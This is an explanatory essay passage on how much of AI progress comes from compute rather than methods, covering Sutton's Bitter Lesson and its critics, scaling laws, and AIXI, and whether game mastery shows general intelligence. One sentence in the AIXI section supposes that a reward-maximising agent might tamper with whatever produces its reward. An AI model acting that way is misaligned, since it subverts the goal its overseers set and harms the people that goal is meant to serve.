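# Whether computing power alone explains AI progress, and whether mastering games shows general intelligence

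## The two disputes and the terms needed to follow them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make machines do things that ordinarily take human intelligence, such as playing chess, translating a text or proving a theorem. Two disputes run through its history. The first is about how much of its progress comes from more computing power and how much from better methods. The second is about whether a machine that beats every human at chess or Go, or outscores experts on an examination, has anything like general intelligence, which means roughly the ability to perform or learn a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones.

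Much of the early evidence came from board games. In 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of Go, a game with far more possible positions than the universe has atoms. The argument has since moved to language models and the tests researchers set for them. These models learn to predict text and can then write, program and answer questions.

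Both disputes involve the question of how a machine won. If AlphaGo beat Lee only because DeepMind could pay for more calculation than anyone before it, and used it to run a procedure that worked only for Go, then the match is evidence about Go and hardware budgets but offers little evidence about intelligence. If AlphaGo won with a general method, one that could learn other things about as readily, the match is evidence about much more than Go.

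Both readings have had defenders. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) recalls how chess researchers reacted to Deep Blue's victory. Many had spent years building human understanding of chess into their programs, and they objected that "brute force" had won this time but was not a general strategy and was not how people played. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2026), draws a different lesson from Go. He points to AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that taught itself Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) from the rules alone, and he expects AlphaGo's search and planning techniques to be critical for artificial general intelligence. Hassabis is not a neutral witness, but the 1997 objection that the winning method was not general is harder to make against a system that learned three games.

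"Computing power won" and "a general method won" can both be true of the same victory, because a general method can also need enormous amounts of calculation. Sutton's thesis is that, in the long run, successful methods have both traits. To judge how much a victory shows about intelligence, one therefore has to know how closely the method fitted the game as well as the size of the computer.

### Words for machines and games

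*Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. It is usually measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that the largest training runs probably use more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. They estimate that the most compute-intensive models have used about five times more compute each year.

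Most of the systems discussed here, from AlphaGo onwards, rely on *neural networks*. A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections, called weights or parameters, determine its output for a given input. *Training* adjusts the weights over many examples to improve the outputs. *Inference* is running the trained network on a new input. Training uses compute once, while inference uses it every time somebody uses the system. To some extent, developers can use more compute at inference instead of training the network further. For example, a Go program can examine more positions before it moves, and a language model can write out intermediate steps before it answers. A statement about how much compute a system used is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether it covers training or inference.

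*Search* means examining possible future moves, or candidate answers, before choosing one. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that looks at every sequence four moves deep (two for each side) must consider about 1.5 million sequences. Faster hardware lets a program look further ahead, but each additional move multiplies the number of sequences by about 35. A program can instead look at fewer moves and choose them well. AlphaGo did this with two neural networks, which Google DeepMind describes as a policy network that selects moves and a value network that predicts the winner.

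*Self-play* is training a program on games it plays against copies of itself. Its advantage is that the supply of practice games depends on how much compute the developer has rather than on how many games humans have recorded.

An *Elo rating* is a number for playing strength. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If one player's rating exceeds another's by *d* points, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

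$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 200 Elo points gives an expected score of about 76%, and a lead of 400 points about 91%. A rating summarises a player's results against a particular pool of opponents. It doesn't show how the player gets those results, and ratings in Go and chess are not on a common scale.

### What the claim about compute can mean

People who say AI progress is "all compute" may be making any of three claims, and an argument against one often does not refute the others.

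The boldest claim is that enough compute will produce AI, whatever the method. Taken literally, this is false, since a chess program that picks its moves at random plays no better on a faster machine. A more careful version is that some simple, known method would produce AI on a big enough computer. Chess fits this version because the game is finite, so a program that examined every possible continuation would play perfectly, though no real computer has the time to do this. It is harder to tell whether other tasks resemble chess in this respect. Understanding AI's newsletter essay *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* attributes the steady improvement of chess software to the game's simple, deterministic rules and to the fact that both players can see the whole board. It argues that most important cognitive tasks are different.

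A second claim, held by Sutton, is that compute sets the pace of progress because general methods can make use of more of it. He argues that the cost of computation falls exponentially, and that researchers who build their own knowledge into a system gain in the short term and then stall. Methods that keep improving with more computation, chiefly search and learning, overtake those systems. The method matters a great deal on this view, because one that cannot use extra compute falls behind. Someone who accepts this claim therefore has good reason to reject the literal form of the sufficiency claim.

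The third claim, a statistical one, is that compute accounts for most of the measured gains in some field over some period. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reaches that conclusion for the training of language models between 2012 and 2023. The answer may differ in other fields, and the paper's survey of earlier work includes an experiment on SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems, so better methods had contributed about as much as two decades of better hardware.

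Denying that compute is sufficient doesn't settle the claims about pace and measured gains. A person can believe that no amount of extra hardware would have turned Deep Blue into a translator and still accept Sutton's history and the estimate by Ho and colleagues. So in the argument over Go, showing that AlphaGo needed clever ideas refutes only the view that any method would have worked.

One of the claims about pace and measured gains could also be true while the other is false. The most valuable new methods of a decade may have been valuable because they let researchers use larger computers. A statistical estimate might then attribute most of the gains to methods, even though the growth of compute determined when each advance arrived.

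### How to divide the credit

Estimates of compute's share usually start from a *scaling law*, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its compute, size or training data. Ho and colleagues take theirs from work that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *L* is the model's error at predicting the next piece of text, *N* is its number of parameters and *D* is the amount of text in its training data. *E* is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to results from real models. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion pieces of training text takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. The exponents determine how quickly the error falls as the model and its data grow. If α were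 0.3, each tenfold increase in parameters would halve the middle term.

*Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that lets a system reach the same performance with less compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute that a given level of capability requires. They give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By their figure, better methods cut the training compute needed to match its error by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

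The same idea applies to a single invention, whose *compute-equivalent gain* is the factor by which compute would have to rise under the old method to match the new one. A technique that halves the compute needed for some result has a gain of 2. One way to measure this gain is an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one component of a system to see what it contributed. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this with a small language model in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They swapped out one component at a time, such as the rule for updating the weights during training, and measured how much compute the altered model took to reach a fixed level of error.

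With these terms the simplest division of credit takes only a few lines. The numbers here are invented. Over some period the compute in a typical training run grows 100 times, and methods become 10 times more efficient. A run at the end of the period then achieves what would have taken 1,000 times the original compute under the original methods. Researchers call this combined quantity *effective compute*. Because the two factors multiply, one compares their logarithms, which add:

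$$\frac{\log 100}{\log 100 + \log 10} = \frac{2}{2+1} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Compute accounted for two thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and methods for the remaining third. A logarithmic scale is also reasonable because it counts multiplications, and under a scaling law, each multiplication of resources by the same factor removes about the same proportion of the error that scale can still reduce.

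Ho and colleagues do this calculation for the years 2014 to 2023. They estimate that physical compute grew about a million-fold and that improved methods contributed a gain of about 22,000-fold, which gives compute a share of roughly 58%.

Such a figure compares how fast compute grew and methods improved, and doesn't measure how useful either is. If budgets for computers had stayed flat for those nine years, compute's share would have been zero, even though compute would have been as useful as before. The figure is also a share of the growth in effective compute, not of the growth in what the systems could do. And the calculation assumes that the two factors are independent, so that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found this to be untrue of some of the most important methods in language modelling.

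### Skill, breadth and the ability to learn

The word "intelligent" is at least as ambiguous as "compute". People who call a machine intelligent may be referring to its *skill*, which is how well it does a particular task; its *breadth*, which is the range of tasks it can do; or its *ability to learn* new tasks, especially from little practice.

Actual machines have had some of these without the others. Deep Blue had extraordinary skill at one game but no breadth, and according to Sutton, learning played no large part in it. AlphaZero had more skill and could master several games from their rules. Hassabis reports that it took only hours to master chess, but in that time it played a great many games against itself, far faster than any human could. Language models have the breadth that both lacked, but their skill is very uneven. Bengio and colleagues, summarising the evidence to the end of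 2025, describe systems that answered graduate-level science questions yet failed at counting the objects in a picture.

Common definitions mostly concern skill and breadth. In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues define a *narrow* system as one that performs one task or a few very similar ones, a *general-purpose* system as one that performs a variety, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. A machine could in principle qualify as AGI under this definition without being able to learn anything further. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

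Breadth and learning ability are arguably connected. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) presents general intelligence as a matter of degree, because a system that learns more efficiently can acquire a broader range of skills. But breadth does not reliably show learning ability, because a developer can also produce it by training a system on a great many tasks. Someone who sees only the finished system may find it hard to tell whether it could handle a task its developer left out. The same problem arises within a single game. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) points out that training data and prior knowledge can inflate performance at chess or Go. This bears on the dispute about compute, because so much practice requires it. The amount of practice a machine had need not matter to someone who means skill by "intelligence", but it is central for someone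 who means learning ability.

For systems that do more than play games, the evidence comes mostly from *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. A score measures skill at those tasks. Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for whether it also measures the ability in the benchmark's name. Scores can also mislead because of *contamination*, which means that the test problems or their answers were in a model's training data. The model may then be reproducing solutions it could not have worked out. A benchmark reaches *saturation* when top scores are so high that it no longer separates one system from another.

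A model usually takes a test with the help of software called a *harness*, which gives it the task, manages its memory and carries out its actions, for instance by running the code it writes. The same model can do better or worse with a different harness, so comparing two scores requires knowing which harness each model used.

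## Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" and the replies to it

The idea that compute sets the pace of AI progress spread mostly through "The Bitter Lesson", a short blog post that Sutton published on 13 March 2019. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. People now cite his post for more than he claimed in it.

Sutton starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, and generalises it to an exponential fall in the cost of computation. If that cost halved every two years, for example, the same budget would buy 32 times as much computation after a decade. A typical research project is too short to benefit much from this fall. Its members treat their computing power as fixed, which leaves building in human knowledge of the problem as almost the only way to do better.

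Sutton admits that researchers could in principle both build in human knowledge and rely on more computing power. In practice, he says, time spent on one approach is time not spent on the other, people become attached to their approach, and building in human knowledge complicates programs in ways that make extra computing power harder to use.

He supports this with four histories:

- In chess, deep search on special hardware beat programs designed around human understanding of the game.
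- In Go, researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search. Success came some 20 years after chess, from large-scale search combined with self-play.
- In speech recognition, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition in the 1970s. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which infer a hidden sequence (the words) from an observed one (the sound). The statistical methods did far more calculation, and they won.
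- In computer vision, early programs searched for edges or simple solid shapes. Neural networks that learn from examples replaced them.

Sutton argues from these cases that researchers build knowledge into their systems, which helps at first and satisfies them. In his account, this approach then stalls and even gets in the way of progress, and search and learning, which keep improving with more compute, overtake it. He concludes that researchers should stop building in theories of how minds handle space, objects or symmetry, and build in only methods that let a system discover such things for itself.

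Compute is still not sufficient on its own. In discussing speech recognition, Sutton says that massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use", so progress there also depended on method.

### Brooks's objections: where the human effort goes

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied six days later with six objections in *A Better Lesson* (2019). In four of them, he argues about different parts of a system that human ingenuity is still needed, only in a different place. The other two are about cost.

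Brooks begins with convolution, the design behind the image-recognition networks of the time. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in a picture, so it can recognise an object wherever it appears. Human designers built in this property, and Brooks argues that making a network learn it would take many times more computation. Sutton had already listed convolution among the few things that modern vision systems keep. That is awkward for his argument, since convolution encodes a symmetry of space, and he lists both space and symmetries among the things not to build in.

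Later evidence on this point is mixed. Michael Nielsen, a self-described outsider to the field, collected some of it in *Reflections on "The Bitter Lesson"* (2021). The physicist Kyle Cranmer told him that some problems in lattice field theory, a way of simulating particle physics on a grid, are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once researchers build in the symmetries. In image recognition, by contrast, transformers, the type of network behind language models, learn from data much of what convolution assumes, and given enough training pictures they have matched or beaten convolutional networks. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggested to Nielsen that the lesson applies mostly where people's knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. That seems about right, since a physicist can write down a symmetry exactly but a chess master can't write down exactly what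 makes a position good.

The objection about training data has held up better. Brooks describes a network that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake no human makes, because people know that stop signs are red. Engineers could fix this with more labelled pictures, but the labels would then supply the human knowledge. Language models also rely on human work done for their training, although most of their training text was written for other purposes. According to a report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), later stages of training use feedback from thousands of people, and the cost of employing those people is a major bottleneck.

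Brooks also objects that people must design a specific network and training routine for most problems. The word "specific" now looks too strong, since AlphaZero used one method for three games and transformers handle both text and pictures. People still design the networks and training routines, however, and Sutton himself said in a 2025 interview that when a deep network handles new cases well, it is because researchers tinkered until it did.

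His objection about chips has a similar record. Brooks expected designers to tailor hardware so closely to particular networks that every new machine-learning problem would need new hardware. That did not happen, because graphics processors (GPUs) work for a wide range of networks. But the AAAI panel finds AI research increasingly tied to dedicated hardware, which people also have to design.

Brooks sums up Sutton's advice as "just use more computation", which Sutton did not say, so part of Brooks's reply doesn't address Sutton's actual argument. His remaining point is that we should count all the human work a method requires. If a new method saves the work of ten chess experts but needs a hundred chip designers and labellers, it has not reduced the human contribution. Sutton's answer is that the two kinds of work differ in value, since a rule about rooks helps only a chess program, while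 a better chip or training method helps with thousands of tasks.

### Brooks's objections: what it costs

Brooks complained about the cost of training because a network needs millions of examples or more where a person may need only a handful. Only very large companies have the budgets for training on that scale, and he thought progress made this way was unsustainable. He was right about who could pay, as AAAI notes that scale and cost keep the development of leading models out of universities. The gap in learning efficiency also remains, at least according to OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who said in 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. But the approach proved sustainable for at least the next seven years, during which companies found the money and the models improved a great deal.

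The objection about Moore's law challenges Sutton's premise. Brooks wrote that some chip designers saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip stretching from one year to twenty. He added that power consumption now rose with performance, and compared the 2,500 watts that a self-driving car's computers draw with the 20 watts a human brain uses. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* also describes a physical limit, citing an estimate that heat would make a transistor switch at random once its gate, the part that controls the current, shrank to about 4 or 5 nanometres.

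Hardware has nevertheless kept getting cheaper for the work it does. The online essay *Slowdown After 2028* quotes an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the calculation a dollar buys grows 1.39 times a year after inflation, which doubles it about every two years. The essay also puts the growth of the largest training systems at 160-fold in four years, or 3.55 times a year. Together the two figures show how much of the growth came from falling prices:

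$$\frac{\log 1.39}{\log 3.55} \approx 0.26$$

On a logarithmic scale, cheaper calculation accounts for about a quarter of the growth. The rest came from spending, which must have grown by a factor of about 2.55 a year. This weakens Brooks's forecast of stagnation. It also weakens Sutton's claim that massively more computation "inevitably" becomes available, because most of the recent increase depended on investors who chose to pay for it and could stop.

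### Whether four histories make a law

Sutton picked his four cases in 2019, knowing how each had ended. A fair test would also count general methods that had plenty of compute and failed, but he lists none. The computer scientist Shimon Whiteson raised a related complaint soon after the post appeared. Matthew Clifford summarises it in *What drives progress in AI?* as neglect of the role of failure in research. Sutton's cases also overlap. Chess and Go both used search, and the later work in speech and vision used deep learning, so the four cases may amount to about two independent ones. All four tasks also have answers that are easy to score, which suits methods that need millions of attempts.

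Nielsen offers counterexamples. Nobody uses deep learning to build an operating system or a pocket calculator. In factoring large whole numbers, he says, mathematical insight has brought far more progress than faster hardware. Nielsen thinks that dismissing these cases as not AI problems rules out counterexamples by definition, since people may call a problem "AI" precisely because methods based on human understanding have trouble with it.

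Nielsen also objects to the word "ultimately". Sutton says that general methods are ultimately the most effective, but doesn't say when. Go took two decades longer than chess, and statistics took over language processing only "gradually over decades", so Sutton's claim is little help to someone choosing a method for the next five years. Nielsen suggests, only as a guess, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 computers. Deep Blue combined massive search with a great deal of expert chess knowledge, which makes Sutton's opening example a less clear case of general methods winning than he suggests.

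The claim is also very hard to refute because it gives no date, so a defender can always say that the compute has not arrived yet. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argue that we can test whether a model's error falls along a particular curve as compute grows. They argue that we cannot test the claim that unexpected new abilities will emerge as it grows, unless the claim predicts which abilities and when. Sutton's lesson resembles the untestable claim. In 2025 he weakened it himself, calling it an empirical observation about one 70-year period that need not hold for the next 70. The lesson is well supported as a warning about a common mistake, but four selected cases are not enough to establish it as a law.

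### Language models as a test of the lesson

Sutton's cases were hand-picked, so a case that came later is a better test of his lesson. Large language models took off after 2019, and many people think they confirm it. The economist Brad DeLong (2025) writes in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* that they have proved the lesson truer than Sutton would have dared to imagine.

Sutton is less sure that language models are an example of the bitter lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that they are "not 'bitter lesson'-pilled". Sutton replied that language models are clearly a way of using massive computation, but also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. The supply of human writing is limited. He expects systems that learn from their own experience, by acting and seeing what happens, to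 overtake language models, and he said this would be another instance of the lesson.

Patel objected that a developer could combine the two approaches by starting with a language model, which can already suggest a reasonable approach to most problems, and then training it further by experience. He pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to planning than to learning how the physical world behaves. He saw no reason in principle why starting from human knowledge must fail, but said that in practice it always had, perhaps because people become locked into that approach.

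In his reply, Sutton appeals to the same few histories. The reply also shows how loosely the lesson fits the evidence. If language models keep improving, DeLong can count that as confirmation of the lesson, and Sutton can do the same if something else replaces them, so either outcome would give the lesson little support. Making it testable would require deciding beforehand whether training on human text counts as "learning" or as "building in knowledge", and it is plausibly both.

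Sara Hooker, who formerly led research at the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the link between training compute and performance has become uncertain and that smaller models now routinely beat much larger ones. Her examples include Llama-3 8B and Aya 23 8B, which have about 8 billion parameters each and outperform Falcon 180B and BLOOM 176B. She credits techniques that add little training compute, such as tuning models to follow instructions or having them write out their reasoning. She adds that scaling laws reliably predict only a model's error on text, not how well it will do at particular tasks.

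The comparison of sizes is weaker evidence than it seems, because training compute depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters. Under the 6 × *N* × *D* rule, an 8-billion-parameter model uses as much compute as a 176-billion-parameter one if it trains on 22 times as much text. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on roughly 40 times as much text as BLOOM, so the smaller model used more training compute. Falcon is a better example for Hooker, since it used several times more compute than Llama-3 8B and still performed worse. Distillation, another technique on her list, trains a small model on the output of a large one, so it also depends on the compute used to train the large one.

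Diminishing returns to scale are also not new. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that language models have always needed exponentially more compute for steady gains in quality, and that a year of better algorithms reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 3 without changing that relationship. Hooker's case therefore needs evidence that returns are falling faster than the old curves implied. According to the newsletter Transformer, another reason companies held back from much larger initial training runs in 2025 is that they had too little compute to do that and also run experiments, refine their models and serve users, and these other uses gave better returns.

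Sutskever's version is more moderate. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. During the age of scaling, companies had a recipe for training on text that improved results predictably as they spent more. But the text is finite, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He therefore thinks the field is back to research, "just with big computers". This position is still fairly close to Sutton's, since he is looking for better ways to use compute and doesn't plan to do without it. He sounded different in an interview with Patel a few years earlier, when he was still at OpenAI. Patel headed part of that interview "New ideas are overrated".

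Both critics have money at stake, as do the companies they criticise. TechCrunch's *Why Cohere's ex-AI research lead is betting against the scaling race* describes Hooker's new startup as a bet that other breakthroughs will be needed. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion.

Replies from early 2026 did not settle much. Philipp Dubach, who writes about his own investments, noted that Hooker's paper appeared just as the largest cloud companies were committing another $500 billion to hardware, and concluded that she was either early to a great insight or about to be very publicly wrong. *Learning the Bitter Lesson at EconLog* (2026), from Economist Writing Every Day, restates the essay as a finding that methods that scale with computation outperform those that rely on human expertise.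 It uses chess as the example but leaves out the expertise built into Deep Blue.

### What the AAAI survey measured

Sceptics about scaling often cite a survey that AAAI ran for its report, whose 24-member panel included Brooks. Of the 475 respondents, about 20% were students, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% gave a corporate research laboratory, and just over half were in North America. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield artificial general intelligence, 76% of those who answered chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

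Fortune (2025) cited this result as support for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said that scaling up language models alone would not lead to human-level AI. It described his view as apparently backed by a majority of academics in the field. The sample doesn't fully support that description, because respondents chose whether to take part and then which topics to answer questions on. Only 31% answered the questions on robots and other embodied systems, where the AAAI report warns of self-selection, and 36% answered those in its chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If about a third also answered on general intelligence, the 76% is a share of some 160 people. Self-selection is a larger concern than random error, which for a group that size is about 7 percentage points, too little to threaten the majority.

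The question's wording also matters, because "current approaches" covers more than language models and its meaning shifts as methods change. The project ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, and by November 2025 Sutskever was repeating reports that companies spent more compute on reinforcement learning than on the initial training on text. The question is also about whether scaling is enough, so a respondent could say no and still believe that compute drives most progress, or that the missing idea will need enormous computers. Sutton's remarks about language models suggest that he might well have answered "unlikely".

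The survey is decent evidence that doubts about scaling were common among AI researchers in early 2025, especially academic ones. It is much weaker evidence about whether scaling will work, because nobody has a record of successful forecasts about general intelligence to check these experts against. Their training may also bias them towards one answer. In the same survey, 61.8% of those who took the questions on reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning hand-written rules and explicit logic. By Sutton's account, most computer-chess researchers shared this preference in 1997. But their mistake about chess does not show that today's majority is wrong about general intelligence, which has not yet had a decisive test.

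## AIXI, brain-based forecasts and whether unlimited computing power would be enough

The AAAI respondents were judging whether more compute would be enough with methods similar to those of 2025. A cleaner question is whether anyone would know what program to run on a computer of unlimited speed, and for chess the answer is yes.

The program is exhaustive *minimax*. It lists every possible continuation to the end of the game and scores each ending, say +1 if White wins, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black wins. Then it works backwards, assuming that White always picks the highest score available and Black the lowest. Take a toy game that lasts three moves (White's, Black's, then White's again), with two options at every turn and so eight possible endings:

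| White's opening move | Black's reply | Endings White can then choose from | Best for White |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | +1 or +1 | +1 |
| A | A2 | −1 or −1 | −1 |
| B | B1 | 0 or −1 | 0 |
| B | B2 | +1 or 0 | +1 |

Minimax scores A at −1 because Black would reply A2 and White would lose, even though two of A's four endings are wins for White. It scores B at 0 because White can still get a draw after Black's best reply, B1. Minimax therefore plays B, and it does so without needing any rule for recognizing a good position.

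Real chess is far too big to search exhaustively. In "Programming a Computer for Playing Chess" (1950), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated about 1,000 possibilities for each pair of moves and 40 pairs in a typical game, which gives 10<sup>120</sup> continuations. A machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. Alpha-beta search, which skips moves that cannot change the result, reduces the work, but the search would still take far too long.

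The only obstacle in chess is computing time. The rules define which moves are legal, what each move does and who has won, so the program doesn't have to learn anything about its environment.

### AIXI, a program for an infinitely fast computer

The nearest thing to minimax for general intelligence is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 and developed it in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). At each step the agent takes an action *a*, then receives an observation *o* and a numerical reward *r*. At step *k*, looking ahead to a final step *m*, it chooses

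$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. *U* is a universal computer, which can run any program. Each program *q* is a guess about how the world works. It takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. The last sum includes only the programs whose output matches both everything the agent has seen so far and the possible future it is considering. Each of these programs has a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>, where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight, so simpler explanations count for more.

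The expression in square brackets adds up the rewards from now until the final step. The alternating maxima and sums resemble minimax. In both methods the agent picks its best action at each turn, but minimax assumes an opponent will choose the worst reply for the agent, while AIXI takes a weighted average over what the world might do.

Suppose only two programs fit the agent's history, one 10 bits long and one 13 bits long. The shorter gets eight times the weight of the longer, so their weights are 8/9 and 1/9. The shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for pulling the left lever and 0 for the right. The longer predicts 0 for the left and 5 for the right. The expected reward is therefore 8/9 for the left lever and 5/9 for the right, so AIXI pulls the left.

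Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, turned the same idea into a definition of intelligence in 2007. Their *universal intelligence* measure scores an agent π across every environment that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here μ is an environment, *E* is the set of all of them, *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program that simulates μ, and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect there, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. An agent scores well by earning reward in many environments, with simple ones counting most. Deep Blue would score almost nothing, and AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction. The measure leaves out the computing resources an agent uses, so needing a computer the size of a galaxy would not lower its score. Chollet's rival definition is based on learning efficiency, so an agent that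 needed a great deal of practice would score lower.

### What AIXI still needs

Nobody can run AIXI. To find the weights, a computer would have to determine which programs reproduce the agent's history. Some programs run forever without producing the next output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify the ones that never finish. A faster computer wouldn't solve this, because at any finite speed it would still be waiting for some of them.

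Hutter therefore described a cut-down version of AIXI that considers only programs up to *l* bits long and runs each for at most *t* steps. It needs on the order of *t* × 2<sup>*l*</sup> steps per decision. If *l* is 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, that is about 10<sup>301</sup> times *t*. Cruder approximations run on real machines. Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built one in 2011 that learned noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a small version of Pac-Man from experience. So a large enough finite computer would have a sensible program to run, which people who doubt that computing power is enough sometimes don't concede. But the program would also need things other than computing power.

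AIXI would need a reward signal, which its formula takes as given. In chess, the reward can be based on winning. For a goal such as running a hospital well, somebody has to turn the goal into a number, and an agent that maximises that number might do best by tampering with whatever produces it.

An infinitely fast computer would also need experience. It could simulate every possible world, but it could not tell which one it was in without data. For example, it could not work out a stranger's telephone number by calculation alone. Self-play avoids this problem in games because the rules fully describe the environment, whereas an agent learning about medicine has to wait to see whether patients recover.

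Someone also has to choose the reference machine *U*. A program's length depends on its language, so an explanation that is short in one language may be long in another. Switching languages changes all lengths by at most a fixed amount, and the effect on prediction fades with enough data, but that amount can be enormous. In "Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter constructed reference machines on which AIXI initially assigns a very high probability to receiving zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary behaviour. As long as that behaviour keeps earning a reasonable reward, AIXI never departs from it and so never learns otherwise.

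Some such choice is unavoidable because of the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert proved for learning in 1996. For example, a predictor might see 0, 0, 0 as the first three digits of a four-digit binary sequence. If all 16 possible sequences are equally likely, the last digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so every rule for guessing it is right half the time. A predictor with unlimited compute could list all 16 sequences and would still do no better than a coin toss. Wolpert's general result is that, averaged over all possible patterns, no learning method beats any other on cases it has not seen.

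AIXI avoids the limit set by Wolpert's theorem only because it doesn't treat all patterns as equally likely. The theorem averages over patterns that are mostly pure noise, and nobody thinks the real world is like that. A preference for simple explanations is enough to avoid the limit, which people who cite the theorem against general AI usually overlook. Sutton could accept that preference without building in anything about chess or vision.

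### Moravec's hardware argument and "AI and Compute"

Forecasters have to assume finite computing power, and many have used the brain to estimate how much AI would need. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that AI was held back mainly by the lack of hardware as powerful as a brain. He estimated how much calculation would reproduce what the retina does and scaled it up to the whole brain. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, the result was 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, and Moravec predicted strong AI in about 2010, when supercomputers would reach that speed. Yudkowsky thinks they reached it in 2008, but Japan's Earth Simulator was running at more than three times that speed in 2002. The hardware arrived earlier than forecast, but nobody knew how to build strong AI with it.

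In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI reported in "AI and Compute" that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, a rise of some 300,000-fold. Moore's law would have given less than a tenfold rise over the same period. Many readers concluded that very capable AI was closer than they had thought.

Ryan Carey, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied that the price of compute was falling much more slowly than its use was growing. Companies were making up the difference by spending more, and at that rate even the richest would soon run out of money. But he thought the trend might last long enough to pass some interesting milestones, such as the amount of compute a human brain uses in 18 years.

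His colleague Ben Garfinkel was more pessimistic in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* (revised in 2019). He argued that if compute had grown faster than people realised, each doubling had contributed less to progress than they thought. Someone who assumed that compute had followed Moore's law would have credited the progress of those five years to two or three doublings, when it had taken about 18. The growth was also less sustainable than it had seemed. Garfinkel therefore expected progress to slow fairly soon, and thought AI would be disappointing at that point. He noted that in other fields, such as drug development, people treat rising research spending as bad news.

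This argument assumes that observers already knew how capable the systems were. If they were underrating AI in 2018, they should have responded to the new figures partly by raising their estimate of its abilities. Garfinkel also acknowledged that if human-level AI becomes fairly easy beyond some threshold of compute, faster growth means reaching that threshold sooner. But he doubted that anyone could make a convincing case that such a threshold exists.

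### Cotra's biological anchors

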